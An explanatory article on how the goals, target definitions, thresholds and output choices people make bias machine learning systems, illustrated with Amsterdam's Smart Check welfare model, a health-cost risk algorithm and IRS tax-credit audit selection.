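# How users' goals, definitions and settings bias machine learning

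## At which points do people steer a machine learning system?

Machine learning is a family of methods for building software from examples. To build a spam filter the older way, a programmer writes out the rules. With machine learning, the programmer collects messages that people have already sorted into spam and not spam, and a fitting procedure finds a rule that reproduces the sorting. Banks use such rules to decide on loans, courts use them to estimate who will reoffend, and governments use them to choose which benefit claims to check further.

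The people who commission and operate a machine learning system decide what it should look for, how to define that thing and how to configure the software around the model. Each of these framing choices can bias the results even when the data are sound and the code works. When a system treats people badly, however, suspicion falls more often on the data or the code than on the people who made these choices.

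### From old cases to a new decision

Amsterdam cannot investigate every application for welfare benefits, so it spent several years developing a model, Smart Check, to pick out the ones its investigators should look at. The case is unusually easy to follow because the city disclosed the code and documents to reporters. Smart Check used supervised learning, in which people supply the answers for past cases and the software fits a rule to them.

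Each past application or investigation is a case. For every case, the city has features, which are recorded facts about the applicant. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint newspaper investigation that the Pulitzer Center published. Each case also has a label, "investigation worthy" or not, which is the answer the model should reproduce. The city had 3,400 past investigations to train the model on.

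Let *x* be the features of a case and *y* its label, with *y* = 1 for "investigation worthy" and *y* = 0 otherwise. Training searches for a function *f* such that *f*(*x*) is as close as possible to *y*, on average, across the past cases. With the usual measures of closeness and plenty of data, the best *f*(*x*) is the share of past cases with features *x* that had *y* = 1. For a new application, *f* gives a score between 0 and 1. The city sets a threshold and flags every application that scores above it. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports found in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that Smart Check's threshold was 0.56. A group's selection rate is the share of the group that the city flags.

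So the score estimates how often city employees attached a certain label to similar cases, not dishonesty, hardship or anything else the label leaves out.

### Seven places to steer

People first steer a machine learning system by choosing its goal. Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them ending in rejection. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but never apply for it. That model could use much the same records, but a high score would lead to an offer of money, whereas a high score from Smart Check could lead to a request for bank statements or a home visit. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that more data will not settle which goal is right. Someone who rejects the goal has no reason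 to accept a model that serves it well, even if the model treats different groups evenly.

Next, the city has to define what it is looking for. "Investigation worthy" is a construct, a quality that an institution cares about but cannot observe directly. It could include or exclude honest mistakes on a form, and the city conceded to Lighthouse Reports that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. A definition that covers every meaningful mistake selects different people from one that covers only fraud, and it is probably harder on applicants whose circumstances are complicated to report. An advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates objected that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, while the caseworkers' own process had flagged around 7% of beneficiaries, and more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing.

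A model can train only on recorded data, so the city needs a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model should predict. It might choose the investigator's verdict, the rejection of the application, or the number of euros at stake. Each would be a proxy, a stand-in for the construct, and some proxies are better than others. A flaw in the target does more damage than a flaw in a feature. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) note in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that a biased definition of the target is guaranteed to bias the predictions relative to the construct, while bias in other attributes does not necessarily do so. Training can give an unreliable feature little weight, but it cannot correct the target, *y*, because it fits everything else to *y*. If the city changes the target from whether it rejected the application to how much money was at stake, people with one large discrepancy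 move up the list and people with several trivial ones move down.

The city also decides whose cases go through the model. Amsterdam ran every new application through Smart Check. The Dutch national government was more selective with SyRI, a system that linked official databases to detect fraud. Up to the time of the court case against SyRI, the authorities had used it only in so-called problem districts. The civil rights groups who sued argued that this made irregularities more likely to be found there than in other neighbourhoods, and so confirmed the districts' reputation. Their point holds even for a flawless model. If 5% of claims in two districts of equal size contain an error and the government screens only one district, every error it finds will come from that one. The Hague District Court (2020) did not consider the selection of districts unlawful in itself. It struck down the legislation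 because outsiders could not check how the risk model worked, and therefore whether the safeguards against biased links were enough. A fairness test confined to the screened population would miss the problem because it doesn't examine how that population was chosen.

The threshold determines how many people get a visit. When the city raises it, fewer applicants are investigated without cause, but more real errors go undetected. The right threshold depends on how bad the city thinks a needless investigation is compared with a missed error. In Smart Check's 2023 live pilot of nearly 1,600 applications, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the city wanted it to flag fewer. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low for real conditions because more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", a far higher share than among ordinary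 applicants.

People steer a system when they choose which outputs it can give. Smart Check had two, "research-worthy" and "not research-worthy" in the machine translation of the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*. One enforcement officer checked each flag, another investigated, and an employee of a different department ruled on the benefit. But the system had no output for someone who had probably misread a question and needed a phone call. With such an output, some of the same scores would have led to a call. Mitchell and colleagues make a parallel point about pretrial decisions, where a tool that offers only release, bail or detention leaves out text message reminders of court dates and help with transport. Fairness measures can show whether an institution distributes its available actions evenly, but not whether those actions are acceptable.

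Language models, the technology behind chatbots, add a seventh place, the prompt, which is a written instruction to the model. A city could give such a model the text of an application and a prompt asking for a verdict, without any labelled cases of its own. The prompt then replaces the definition, the target variable and the list of outputs used in Smart Check, and an official can rewrite it in a minute. "Flag any inconsistency" and "flag only signs of deliberate concealment" are different tasks, though neither looks like a design decision. If the official writes only "flag suspicious applications", the meaning of "suspicious" comes from the text the model's developer trained it on.

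### Slant and unfairness

Whether any of this counts as "bias" depends on which of two senses is meant. In its most general sense the word means slant, as Friedman and Nissenbaum observed in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), and a shopper who avoids damaged fruit is biased in that harmless way. An employer who refuses to hire minorities is biased in a moral sense. Friedman and Nissenbaum reserved the word for the moral sense, requiring that the discrimination be both systematic and unfair. A random glitch that ruins one applicant's credit rating fails the first condition. In the 1991 Gulf War, a software error made Patriot missiles less accurate the longer they ran, and at least 28 Americans died as a result. That error fails the second condition because it involved no unfairness.

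The statistical sense of bias is more useful for studying framing choices. It covers any systematic shift of results in one direction, whether or not the shift wrongs anybody. Smart Check shows why these two questions should be kept separate. According to Lighthouse Reports, the first version of the model flagged 53.04% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 34.58% of those with it. Among the people it flagged, however, 39.60% of the Dutch applicants turned out not to warrant investigation, against 33.33% of the others. Both calculations are correct, but a critic can cite the flag rates as evidence of discrimination, while a defender can cite the error rates as evidence that flags were, if anything, better founded for non-Dutch applicants.

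A shift must also be measured against a baseline. The baseline for a recording error is the correct record, but a framing choice is usually compared with another choice the institution could have defended just as well, which makes the moral question harder to settle.

Friedman and Nissenbaum examined 17 computer systems and sorted bias into three classes by origin. Preexisting bias comes from institutions and attitudes, including those of the client who commissions the software. Technical bias comes from design constraints, and from attempts to "quantify the qualitative" and turn human judgments into something a computer can handle. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their values no longer match what the designers assumed. The study's leading example, the airline reservation systems of American and United, involved no faulty data. The systems ranked a journey higher if one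 carrier flew all its legs, which pushed down foreign airlines with few domestic US routes, and travel agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen. Framing choices occur in all three classes. A client's goal is a source of preexisting bias, a formalised construct is a source of technical bias, and an agency that moves a tool to a new population can produce emergent bias.

Twenty years later, Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, examined the problem in machine learning and American employment law. Barocas had previewed the argument for the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). An employer who wants software to find "good" employees must first define "good" as something measurable, called the target variable. Reasonable people will disagree about how, and some definitions can disadvantage legally protected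 groups more than others, often without anyone noticing at the time. Barocas and Selbst also described masking, in which a prejudiced employer uses data mining to find innocuous-looking stand-ins for race or sex and hires by those. Such an employer can also choose a definition of "good" because it screens out a group, then claim business reasons for it. They worried less about masking than about unintended discrimination, which is likely to be far more common and easier to overlook. Intent is already so hard to prove in court that a prejudiced employer gains little from the extra trouble of masking it.

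### When the data and the code are in order

A recent Dutch case shows the other two kinds of fault. The probation services in the Netherlands use an algorithm, OxRec, to estimate whether a suspect or convicted person will reoffend. In February 2026 the country's justice inspectorate, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* that OxRec's formulas had been swapped, and that roughly a quarter of the recommendations misjudged the risk as a result. According to NL Times (2026), the services had been applying the model for prisoners to suspects and the model for suspects to prisoners. This is a coding error that no one defends, and it can be fixed by swapping the formulas back.

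The inspectorate also objected that the tool relied on unrepresentative data, which came from Swedish prisoners and were 16 to 24 years old. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputed this, saying that the team had revised the model for the Dutch prison and probation population and published the results. Evidence about how well the predictions fit Dutch offenders can settle this disagreement. Updating the data or revising the model would not settle whether "reoffending" should include a shoplifting charge.

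In practice the categories overlap. Amsterdam's training cases did not resemble its ordinary applicants, which is a data problem. But that happened because people at the city chose to train on past investigations, and the choice of threshold then made the consequences worse.

Suppose a city receives 1,000 applications, 100 from people with irregular earnings and 900 from everyone else. Its records are complete and correct, and its model predicts perfectly. Forty of the irregular earners and 60 of the others have made a mistake on the form. Two of the irregular earners and 18 of the others have deliberately concealed income. If the target is "any mistake", the city flags 40% of the irregular earners and under 7% of the rest, a sixfold difference. If the target is "deliberate concealment", it flags 2% of each group. Neither version has errors in its data or code, so the sixfold difference comes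 from the choice of target.

Mitchell and colleagues reach the same conclusion from criminal justice, where tools normally count arrests because nobody can count crimes. They write that measuring crime perfectly would free the data of statistical bias, but the data would still be biased in the moral sense, because crime rates also reflect how a society has chosen to define crime.

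## How does a vague aim become something a model can predict?

Institutions usually begin with a broad aim, such as better hires or fewer wasted investigations, and somebody then has to find something in the records that can serve as the target variable. Outsiders seldom see this happen, but Passi and Barocas (2019) give an unusually close account in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, because one of them spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company and conducted more than 50 interviews there.

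### From "good leads" to credit scores

One of the company's subsidiaries, which the study calls CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people, known as leads, who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or a short credit history. CarCorp's project manager wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at salary, others at whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. The business team could agree only that a good lead brought the dealer business, which it narrowed to whether the dealer could finance the person. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became to predict which dealer was most likely to approve each lead's loan and send the lead there. The target variable would be the dealers' past decisions.

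The data scientists rejected this version. CarCorp had handled close to two million leads that year, but dealers had little reason to report whom they had financed, and few did. The data scientists urged the business team to invest in collecting data on dealers' financing decisions. In the meantime, the two teams looked for a target in the records CarCorp already had.

They settled on credit scores. US law barred CarCorp from obtaining a person's exact score without consent, which leads had no reason to give. But affiliates and lending agencies had supplied a rough range for about a tenth of the leads, and these ranges improved the company's predictions of who would get a loan. The business team asked whether machine learning could predict the range for everyone else. However, the suppliers had divided the scores into different ranges, so one might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. Market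 analysis and some word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval, so the business analysts simplified the task to two classes, above 500 and below, and defined a good lead as one in the higher class.

That version failed as well. Too many leads were in the 476 to 525 range, which straddles the line, and the data scientist's best model separated them only slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by zip code did not help. The company did not buy data from the credit bureau Experian, so he could not tell whether it would help. Two months later the company halted the project. The data scientist blamed the data. A business analyst thought his colleagues had expected "magic", and pointed out that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that no dataset captures.

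No single person chose the final target. Business staff set the aim and the credit-score cutoff of 500, the data scientists rejected what the data would not support, and the dealers narrowed the options by not sharing their decisions. Each substitution was small, but together they mattered to borrowers. For example, a borrower with a score of 480 and a steady job might be the kind of customer one particular dealer likes to finance. Matching would send her details to that dealer, but with a cutoff of 500, perhaps no dealer would ever see them. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching is fairer, because it would also reproduce the dealers' existing prejudices, while the credit score might lead dealers to consider people they had previously passed over. The staff never explicitly debated these consequences.

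This is a single project, which the researchers chose because its reformulations were especially visible, though they saw similar dynamics in some of the company's other projects. CarCorp abandoned the project, so it is evidence of how people choose targets, not of harm to borrowers.

### What pushes the choice

In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found much the same trial and error among 15 data scientists they interviewed, eight in education and seven in healthcare. They compared the work to bricolage, which means making do with whatever is at hand. The interviewees wanted a target that captured the construct, but they also wanted it to be simple, need few resources, work at other sites and be something a model could predict. The researchers recruited from their own professional networks, so the study shows which pressures exist but not how common each one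 is.

The available data limit what a team can choose to predict. One interviewee, who worked on an online tutoring platform, wanted to know whether changes to the text helped weak readers, but only a small fraction of schools had supplied reading test scores. The team instead estimated reading ability from how pupils behaved in one early lesson, an idea it took from a published paper. It checked the estimates against the test scores it had, which makes this one of the better-supported proxies in the study.

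Researchers sometimes change their target to one that is easier to predict. One researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes started with heart disease but switched to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. The model's inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the definition of the new target, so its success meant less than it seemed to. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, not to treat patients. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a similar change in planetary science, where a model sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 92% after the investigators merged the types into five and retrained the model. But this may not be an improvement if the people choosing a rover's landing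 site need the distinctions that the merger removed.

It is easier to set a cut-off for predictive performance, which is measured as a number, than for validity, which is whether the target captures the construct. One interviewee required an AUC of at least 0.7 before going ahead with a project. (The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Interviewees were more flexible about validity, which takes an argument to assess. In several projects, Guerdan and colleagues saw "standard erosion", in which people relaxed their demands on validity from one round to the next to gain accuracy or simplicity.

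Effort, as well as the price of data, can affect what a team chooses to predict. An essay-scoring team at a large education company considered predicting several outcomes at once, which would have been more valid, but dropped the idea because the code was harder to maintain. Copying a choice from earlier work also saves effort, but it can backfire. The same team adopted the most prominent performance measure in the literature and got a model that almost never awarded the top mark of six. Some pupils submitted an essay dozens of times trying to get a six.

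Managers' expectations matter because managers have to believe the results. One interviewee built a model that inferred pupils' "engagement" from several outcomes. Engineers and product managers distrusted the model when its results showed that a new product feature had not improved engagement, so the interviewee went back to a single outcome that they regarded as hard data. Misunderstandings at the start are also common. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. The most common cause, according to the technology news site TechSpot, was that the people commissioning a project misunderstood or miscommunicated what problem it should solve.

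The push to use AI sometimes comes from senior managers. At a multinational consumer goods company studied in *Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019), the HR director championed AI for recruitment as part of a wider strategy to digitise HR, and staff picked a target only afterwards. Laws also constrain the choice of target, as CarCorp found with credit scores.

### Testing a target on "good employee"

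Social scientists have long had to put numbers on things like intelligence and social class, and have developed ways to test whether the numbers are meaningful. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these methods to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness*. They describe an operationalisation as a way of inferring a construct, such as "good employee", from things people can observe. One operationalisation of "good employee" is "the applicant with the highest predicted sales", which Passi and Barocas suggest an employer might favour because sales are easy to monitor.

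A measurement can lack reliability or validity, which Jacobs and Wallach illustrate with height. Let *h* be a person's true height, *m* a measurement of it and *e* the error, so that *m* = *h* + *e*. With a decent ruler, the errors average out to zero, and the mean of many measurements approaches *h*. On dating websites, however, people overstate their height, men more than women. If the average exaggeration is *b*, the mean approaches *h* + *b*, no matter how much data anyone collects. Roughly speaking, a measurement lacks reliability if its errors are widely scattered and lacks validity if *b* is large.

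These tests can be applied to a real definition of "good employee", used by a company that van den Broek and colleagues studied. More than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 trainee positions. HR picked 40 top performers by their appraisal scores and had them play games designed to measure cognitive, social and emotional traits. Applicants played the same games, and the software gave each of them a percentage for how closely they matched the top performers.

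Reliability means that similar inputs give similar outputs. Jacobs and Wallach emphasize test–retest reliability, which means that a person's score stays the same unless the person changes. They cite a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. At the consumer goods company, an applicant whom recruiters had rejected with a very low match score opened a second account and scored high. He probably hadn't become a much better employee in between, but he may have practised or cheated, and one case proves little.

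Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds. Face validity means that the measurements look plausible. Appraisal scores have face validity, since good employees tend to get good appraisals. The games' results looked less plausible, and some applicants complained that they did not recognise themselves in them.

An operationalisation has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. Sales figures, as a measure of a good employee, leave out work such as training newcomers and include luck with customers. If managers disagree about what a good employee is, no single measure can cover all their definitions. The form of the calculation matters too. A match percentage makes sense only if the best applicants are the ones who most resemble the current stars. Someone who would be excellent in a different way gets a low score.

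Convergent validity means agreement with other trustworthy measures of the same construct. One sales manager was furious that he could not hire his own intern, who had proved himself on the job but failed the games. Human assessors also turned down applicants with match scores of 92%. The HR manager said that either the people or the software could be failing, and the disagreement alone could not show which. Measures can also agree for a bad reason, for example if appraisals and interviews both reward self-confidence.

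A measure lacks discriminant validity when it picks up something other than the construct it is meant to measure. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who uses past salary to measure employee quality, and so builds existing gender and racial pay gaps into the measure.

Predictive validity means that the scores predict related facts that weren't used to produce them, such as whether a former manager would rehire the person. It differs from the accuracy on new cases that data scientists usually report, because a model could forecast next year's appraisals accurately even if the appraisals mostly rewarded flattery. Hypothesis validity means that the scores agree with what people already have good reason to believe about the construct, for instance that most employees get better at a job during their first year. Jacobs and Wallach concede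 that the line between the two is blurry.

Consequential validity is about what happens when people use the scores. The company wanted a more diverse workforce, but one manager feared that it was "cloning people" by selecting for a single set of traits, and several managers began to look for qualities that the games did not measure. Not everyone would call this a question of validity, but Jacobs and Wallach do because using a measure changes how people understand the construct. Van den Broek and colleagues do not report how the trainees later performed, so their study shows that the definition was in doubt but does not establish that it picked the wrong people.

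### An accurate answer to the wrong question

In healthcare, a target can be recorded correctly and still mislead the people who use it. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) examines a 1995 project meant to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Rich Caruana trained a neural network to predict which patients would die, and it did well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another algorithm, trained on the same data to produce readable rules, linked asthma to a lower risk of death.

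The pattern was real, because doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma. They treated these patients more aggressively, often in intensive care, and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions would have sent home patients whom its care was keeping alive. The invented figures below show how this can happen, assuming that doctors use only asthma to decide who goes to intensive care.

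| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Would die with ordinary care | 20% | 10% |
| Would die with intensive care | 5% | 4% |
| Receive intensive care | 90% | 10% |
| Actually die | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The 6.5% is 90% of 5% plus 10% of 20%. Patients with asthma are at greater risk under either kind of care, yet a smaller share of them die, so a model that predicts deaths perfectly will rank them as safer. The doctors needed to know who would be most likely to die if everyone received the same care, but no hospital has records of that.

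Tal calls this target specification bias, a mismatch between the target as decision makers define it and the target as the labels represent it. Both the label and the outcome the doctors cared about were deaths from pneumonia, but the label described deaths under the care patients actually received. This is not a recording error, because the deaths were counted correctly. It also differs from the usual problem with proxies, in which one kind of thing stands in for another, as when healthcare costs stand in for illness.

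More data from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because the hospital would still treat asthma patients differently. A standard fairness measure would not reveal it either. Tal proposes that doctors and designers specify what they want to hold equal, such as the quality of care, and then investigate how actual practice departs from that. Readable models and statistical methods for separating cause from correlation can help, but deciding which comparisons make sense still requires medical judgment. For example, it would make little sense to allocate care to children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults.

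It is fair to defend the software by saying that machine learning is only supposed to predict what actually happens, but this does not defend a hospital that uses the prediction to decide whom to admit. Tal claims that decision makers typically need hypothetical predictions. This is harder to assess, because Tal supports it with examples and an analogy with physical measurement, not a count of medical tools.

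People sometimes catch such problems in time. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues built a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But the clinic wanted to screen everyone, and doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill. The team found no workaround and dropped the project.

### Deliberate and inadvertent steering

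Steering is deliberate when someone chooses a target to shift the results, and inadvertent when the shift is a side effect of a choice made for other reasons. Suppose two employers define a good employee by total annual sales. One does it because the figures are already in the database. The other wants to hire fewer women, and knows that part-time staff sell less in total and that most of them are women. If the two have the same records, they will get the same model and selection rates. The second employer is doing what Barocas and Selbst called masking, which is hard to prove because the target looks neutral.

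A dishonest team can blame its choice of target on missing data or on an outcome that is hard to predict, and sound credible because many honest projects have the same problems. It can also try a target, look at the results and switch to another, as an honest team might. Where many people make small decisions, as at CarCorp, there may be nobody whose intentions explain the final choice.

Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that predict how large a discount it would take to attract each applicant. In one journalist's example, a university splits a $20,000 scholarship for a needy student into four smaller ones for wealthier students, who pay the rest of their tuition and bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. The university is deliberately pursuing revenue. It may not intend to disadvantage poor applicants, but it can easily foresee that they will lose out.

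*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes how caseworkers may have to alter data when an assessment tool recommends a type of foster home that is not available. They change the entries until the tool recommends a place that exists. They do this deliberately but with good intentions, because there is a shortage of good foster homes. Someone who saw only the database would take the altered entries for an honest assessment.

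The history of a project is therefore better evidence of intent than the model is. The relevant facts are which alternatives the team considered, what it knew about their effects, and whether it kept a lopsided target when another would have served its purpose equally well. Guerdan and colleagues recommend that teams set minimum standards for validity and the other criteria before they start. They would leave the target open, since people often need to work with the data to find out what is possible. If the standards were written down, an outsider could see when a team had lowered them, though not necessarily why.

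## How does the chosen target change who is selected?

A model trained on a proxy ranks people by the proxy. That does little harm if the proxy tracks the construct in the same way for everyone. But if members of one group have lower values of the proxy than equally needy members of another, the model will rank the first group too low, even if it predicts the proxy perfectly. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) uses healthcare examples to argue that badly measured proxies can reproduce racial bias and scale it up, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others.

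### How a proxy raises the bar for one group

Suppose the target variable *A* equals *B* + *d*, where *B* is the construct and *d* is the same for everyone in a group but differs between the two groups. A perfect model gives everyone a score equal to *A*, and people with scores above a threshold *t* are selected. Since *A* > *t* means the same as *B* > *t* − *d*, people in the group with the lower *d* need a higher *B* to be selected.

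For example, let *B* be the cost of the care a patient needs in a year, and *A* the amount that insurers actually spend on the patient. In the first group, *A* equals *B*. In the second, people have more trouble getting to a doctor, so *A* is $2,000 less than *B*. If a hospital offers extra help to everyone with predicted spending above $10,000, patients in the second group must need more than $12,000 of care to get it. A patient in the second group who needs $11,500 of care doesn't get the extra help, while a patient in the first group who needs $10,500 does.

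In practice *d* varies from person to person. The important question is whether the average of *A* among people with the same *B* differs between the groups (E[*A* | *B*, group 1] ≠ E[*A* | *B*, group 2]). If *d* were random noise with the same distribution in both groups, the hospital would still make mistakes, but two people with the same *B* would have the same chance of selection whichever group they belonged to. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* suggests that researchers have neglected errors in labels, perhaps because they often assume that these errors are random. Research on several topics, such as the use of arrests as a stand-in for crimes, suggests that they are not.

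A common fairness check, testing whether the scores are calibrated, will miss the problem. Scores are calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome in each group. The check uses the recorded outcome, which is *A*, so a perfect model of *A* passes. To find the error, an auditor needs a separate measurement of *B*.

### Healthcare costs and health needs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had such a measurement in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They studied a commercial algorithm that an American health system used to choose patients for a care management programme, which gives extra care to people at high risk. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to produce a risk score for the next year. The health system automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk. It referred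 those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, Autor (2025) asks economics students at MIT what could be going wrong with the algorithm, given that it did not use race, its scores were calibrated, and it gave Black and white patients with identical medical histories identical scores.

The "risk" in the risk score was total medical spending, which the algorithm predicted about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But in roughly 100,000 annual scores linked to diagnoses and test results, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They had more chronic conditions, higher blood pressure, and worse diabetes, kidney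 failure and anaemia.

Spending understated how sick Black patients were because they cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared people with the same specific illnesses. Everyone in the data had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, childcare and time off work, and that distrust or discrimination may also keep Black patients from care. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they were getting treatment late.

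To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a fairer list. Starting at the threshold, they replaced healthier white patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. Among the patients the health system would automatically put forward, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That result depends on a count of chronic conditions, which is itself a proxy for health. The count treats mild and severe cases alike, and a person who rarely sees a doctor probably has fewer diagnoses on file. Missing diagnoses would tend to make Black patients look healthier than they were, so this flaw is unlikely to have created the gap. The blood pressure readings and laboratory tests show a gap in the same direction.

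Predicting costs was a defensible choice, because the programme existed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this type. But these programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on things like primary care. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore trained three new models on the same data, each with a different target: total costs, avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

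Each model was reasonably good at identifying people who would score highly on the other models' targets. The largest difference was in predicting costs. Patients ranked in the top 3% by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those ranked in the top 3% by the chronic conditions model. So an institution that switched from predicting costs to predicting health would lose some, but not most, of its ability to find expensive patients.

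*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the researchers later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate. It also notes that the original findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. The size of the gap could differ, but any health system that targets costs risks the same bias if its patients have unequal access to care.

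### Auditing people who claim a tax credit

Most people would agree that a care programme should help sick people, so it is easy to say that the algorithm ranked patients wrongly. The selection of people for tax audits is harder to judge, because a tax authority can reasonably want to find several different things.

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is the largest cash-based safety net programme in the United States. It supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers and is refundable, so the government pays out any part of the credit that exceeds the tax a person owes. In 2014 the maximum credit was $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with three or more. To claim a child, a worker must be related to the child and live with them for more than half the year. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some claimants, usually by post, and typically freezes their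 refunds until the audit is over.

The IRS does not record race, and computers make most of the selections for audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). Even so, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, based on about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more, but this explains only part of the gap. Among EITC claimants alone, the IRS audited Black claimants at an estimated 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of the others.

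Nobody had recorded race, so the researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability *b*ᵢ that taxpayer *i* is Black. *Y*ᵢ is 1 if the IRS audited taxpayer *i* and 0 otherwise. One estimate of the audit rate for Black taxpayers is Σ*b*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / Σ*b*ᵢ, which counts a person with a 70% probability as seven tenths of a Black taxpayer. The same formula with 1 − *b*ᵢ in place of *b*ᵢ estimates the rate for non-Black taxpayers.

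This method understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same *b*. A second method fits a straight line to *Y* against *b* and takes the slope as the gap. It overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, the IRS more often audits those whose names and neighbourhoods suggest they are Black. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race, and found that both conditions held. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates, so the results are given as ranges.

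Elzayn and colleagues still had to find out why the gap existed. Ordinary audit records are a poor guide because the IRS learns whether a return was wrong only by auditing it, and it does not choose returns to audit at random. But it also runs a research programme that examines randomly chosen returns almost line by line. The researchers pooled nearly 72,000 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and kept only the EITC claimants. They then simulated the IRS choosing whom to audit, treating these claimants as the whole population.

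The researchers trained one model to predict how much each person had overclaimed in refundable credits, and another to predict total underreporting, which also includes tax on income the person had hidden. Both were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They ranked everyone by each model's predictions and selected from the top until they reached the real audit rate of 1.45%. They then repeated this with the true amounts to see whom the IRS would select if it could predict perfectly.

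| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

These rates all use the method that tends to understate the gap. Each row has the same population and total number of audits. When the target is credits, Black claimants are audited at 2.6 times the rate of other claimants. When it is total underreporting, they are audited at about a quarter of the rate of other claimants.

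### Why the gap reverses

Total underreporting is the sum of overclaimed credits and other unpaid tax. Suppose one claimant wrongly claims a child and receives $5,000 too much in credits. A contractor hides so much income that he appears to qualify for the EITC, so he overclaims $3,000 in credits and also fails to pay $12,000 in tax. A model that targets overclaimed credits ranks the first claimant higher, with $5,000 against $3,000, while one that targets total underreporting ranks the contractor higher, with $15,000 against $5,000.

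The law limits how much anyone can claim in credits, but hidden income has no such limit, so the largest total underreporting comes mostly from people with businesses. Among the returns with the most total underreporting, 86% had hidden business income and 27% had a wrongly claimed dependant, compared with 27% and 80% among the returns with the largest credit overclaims.

The rates of both errors differ by race. Auditors found a wrongly claimed dependant on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants'. The researchers did not investigate why, but they suggest that the rules for claiming children are part of the reason. A person generally cannot claim an unmarried partner's child, even if the couple live together and share the costs, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. Non-Black claimants were about four times as likely as Black claimants to be among the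 1% who hid the most business income.

The number of audits also matters. Black claimants tended to underreport more than others across most of the range, but this doesn't necessarily lead to more audits of them under both targets. The IRS audits fewer than one in 60 EITC claimants, and the people who underreport the very largest amounts are disproportionately non-Black. The result held at every audit rate the researchers tried, from 0.1% to 3%.

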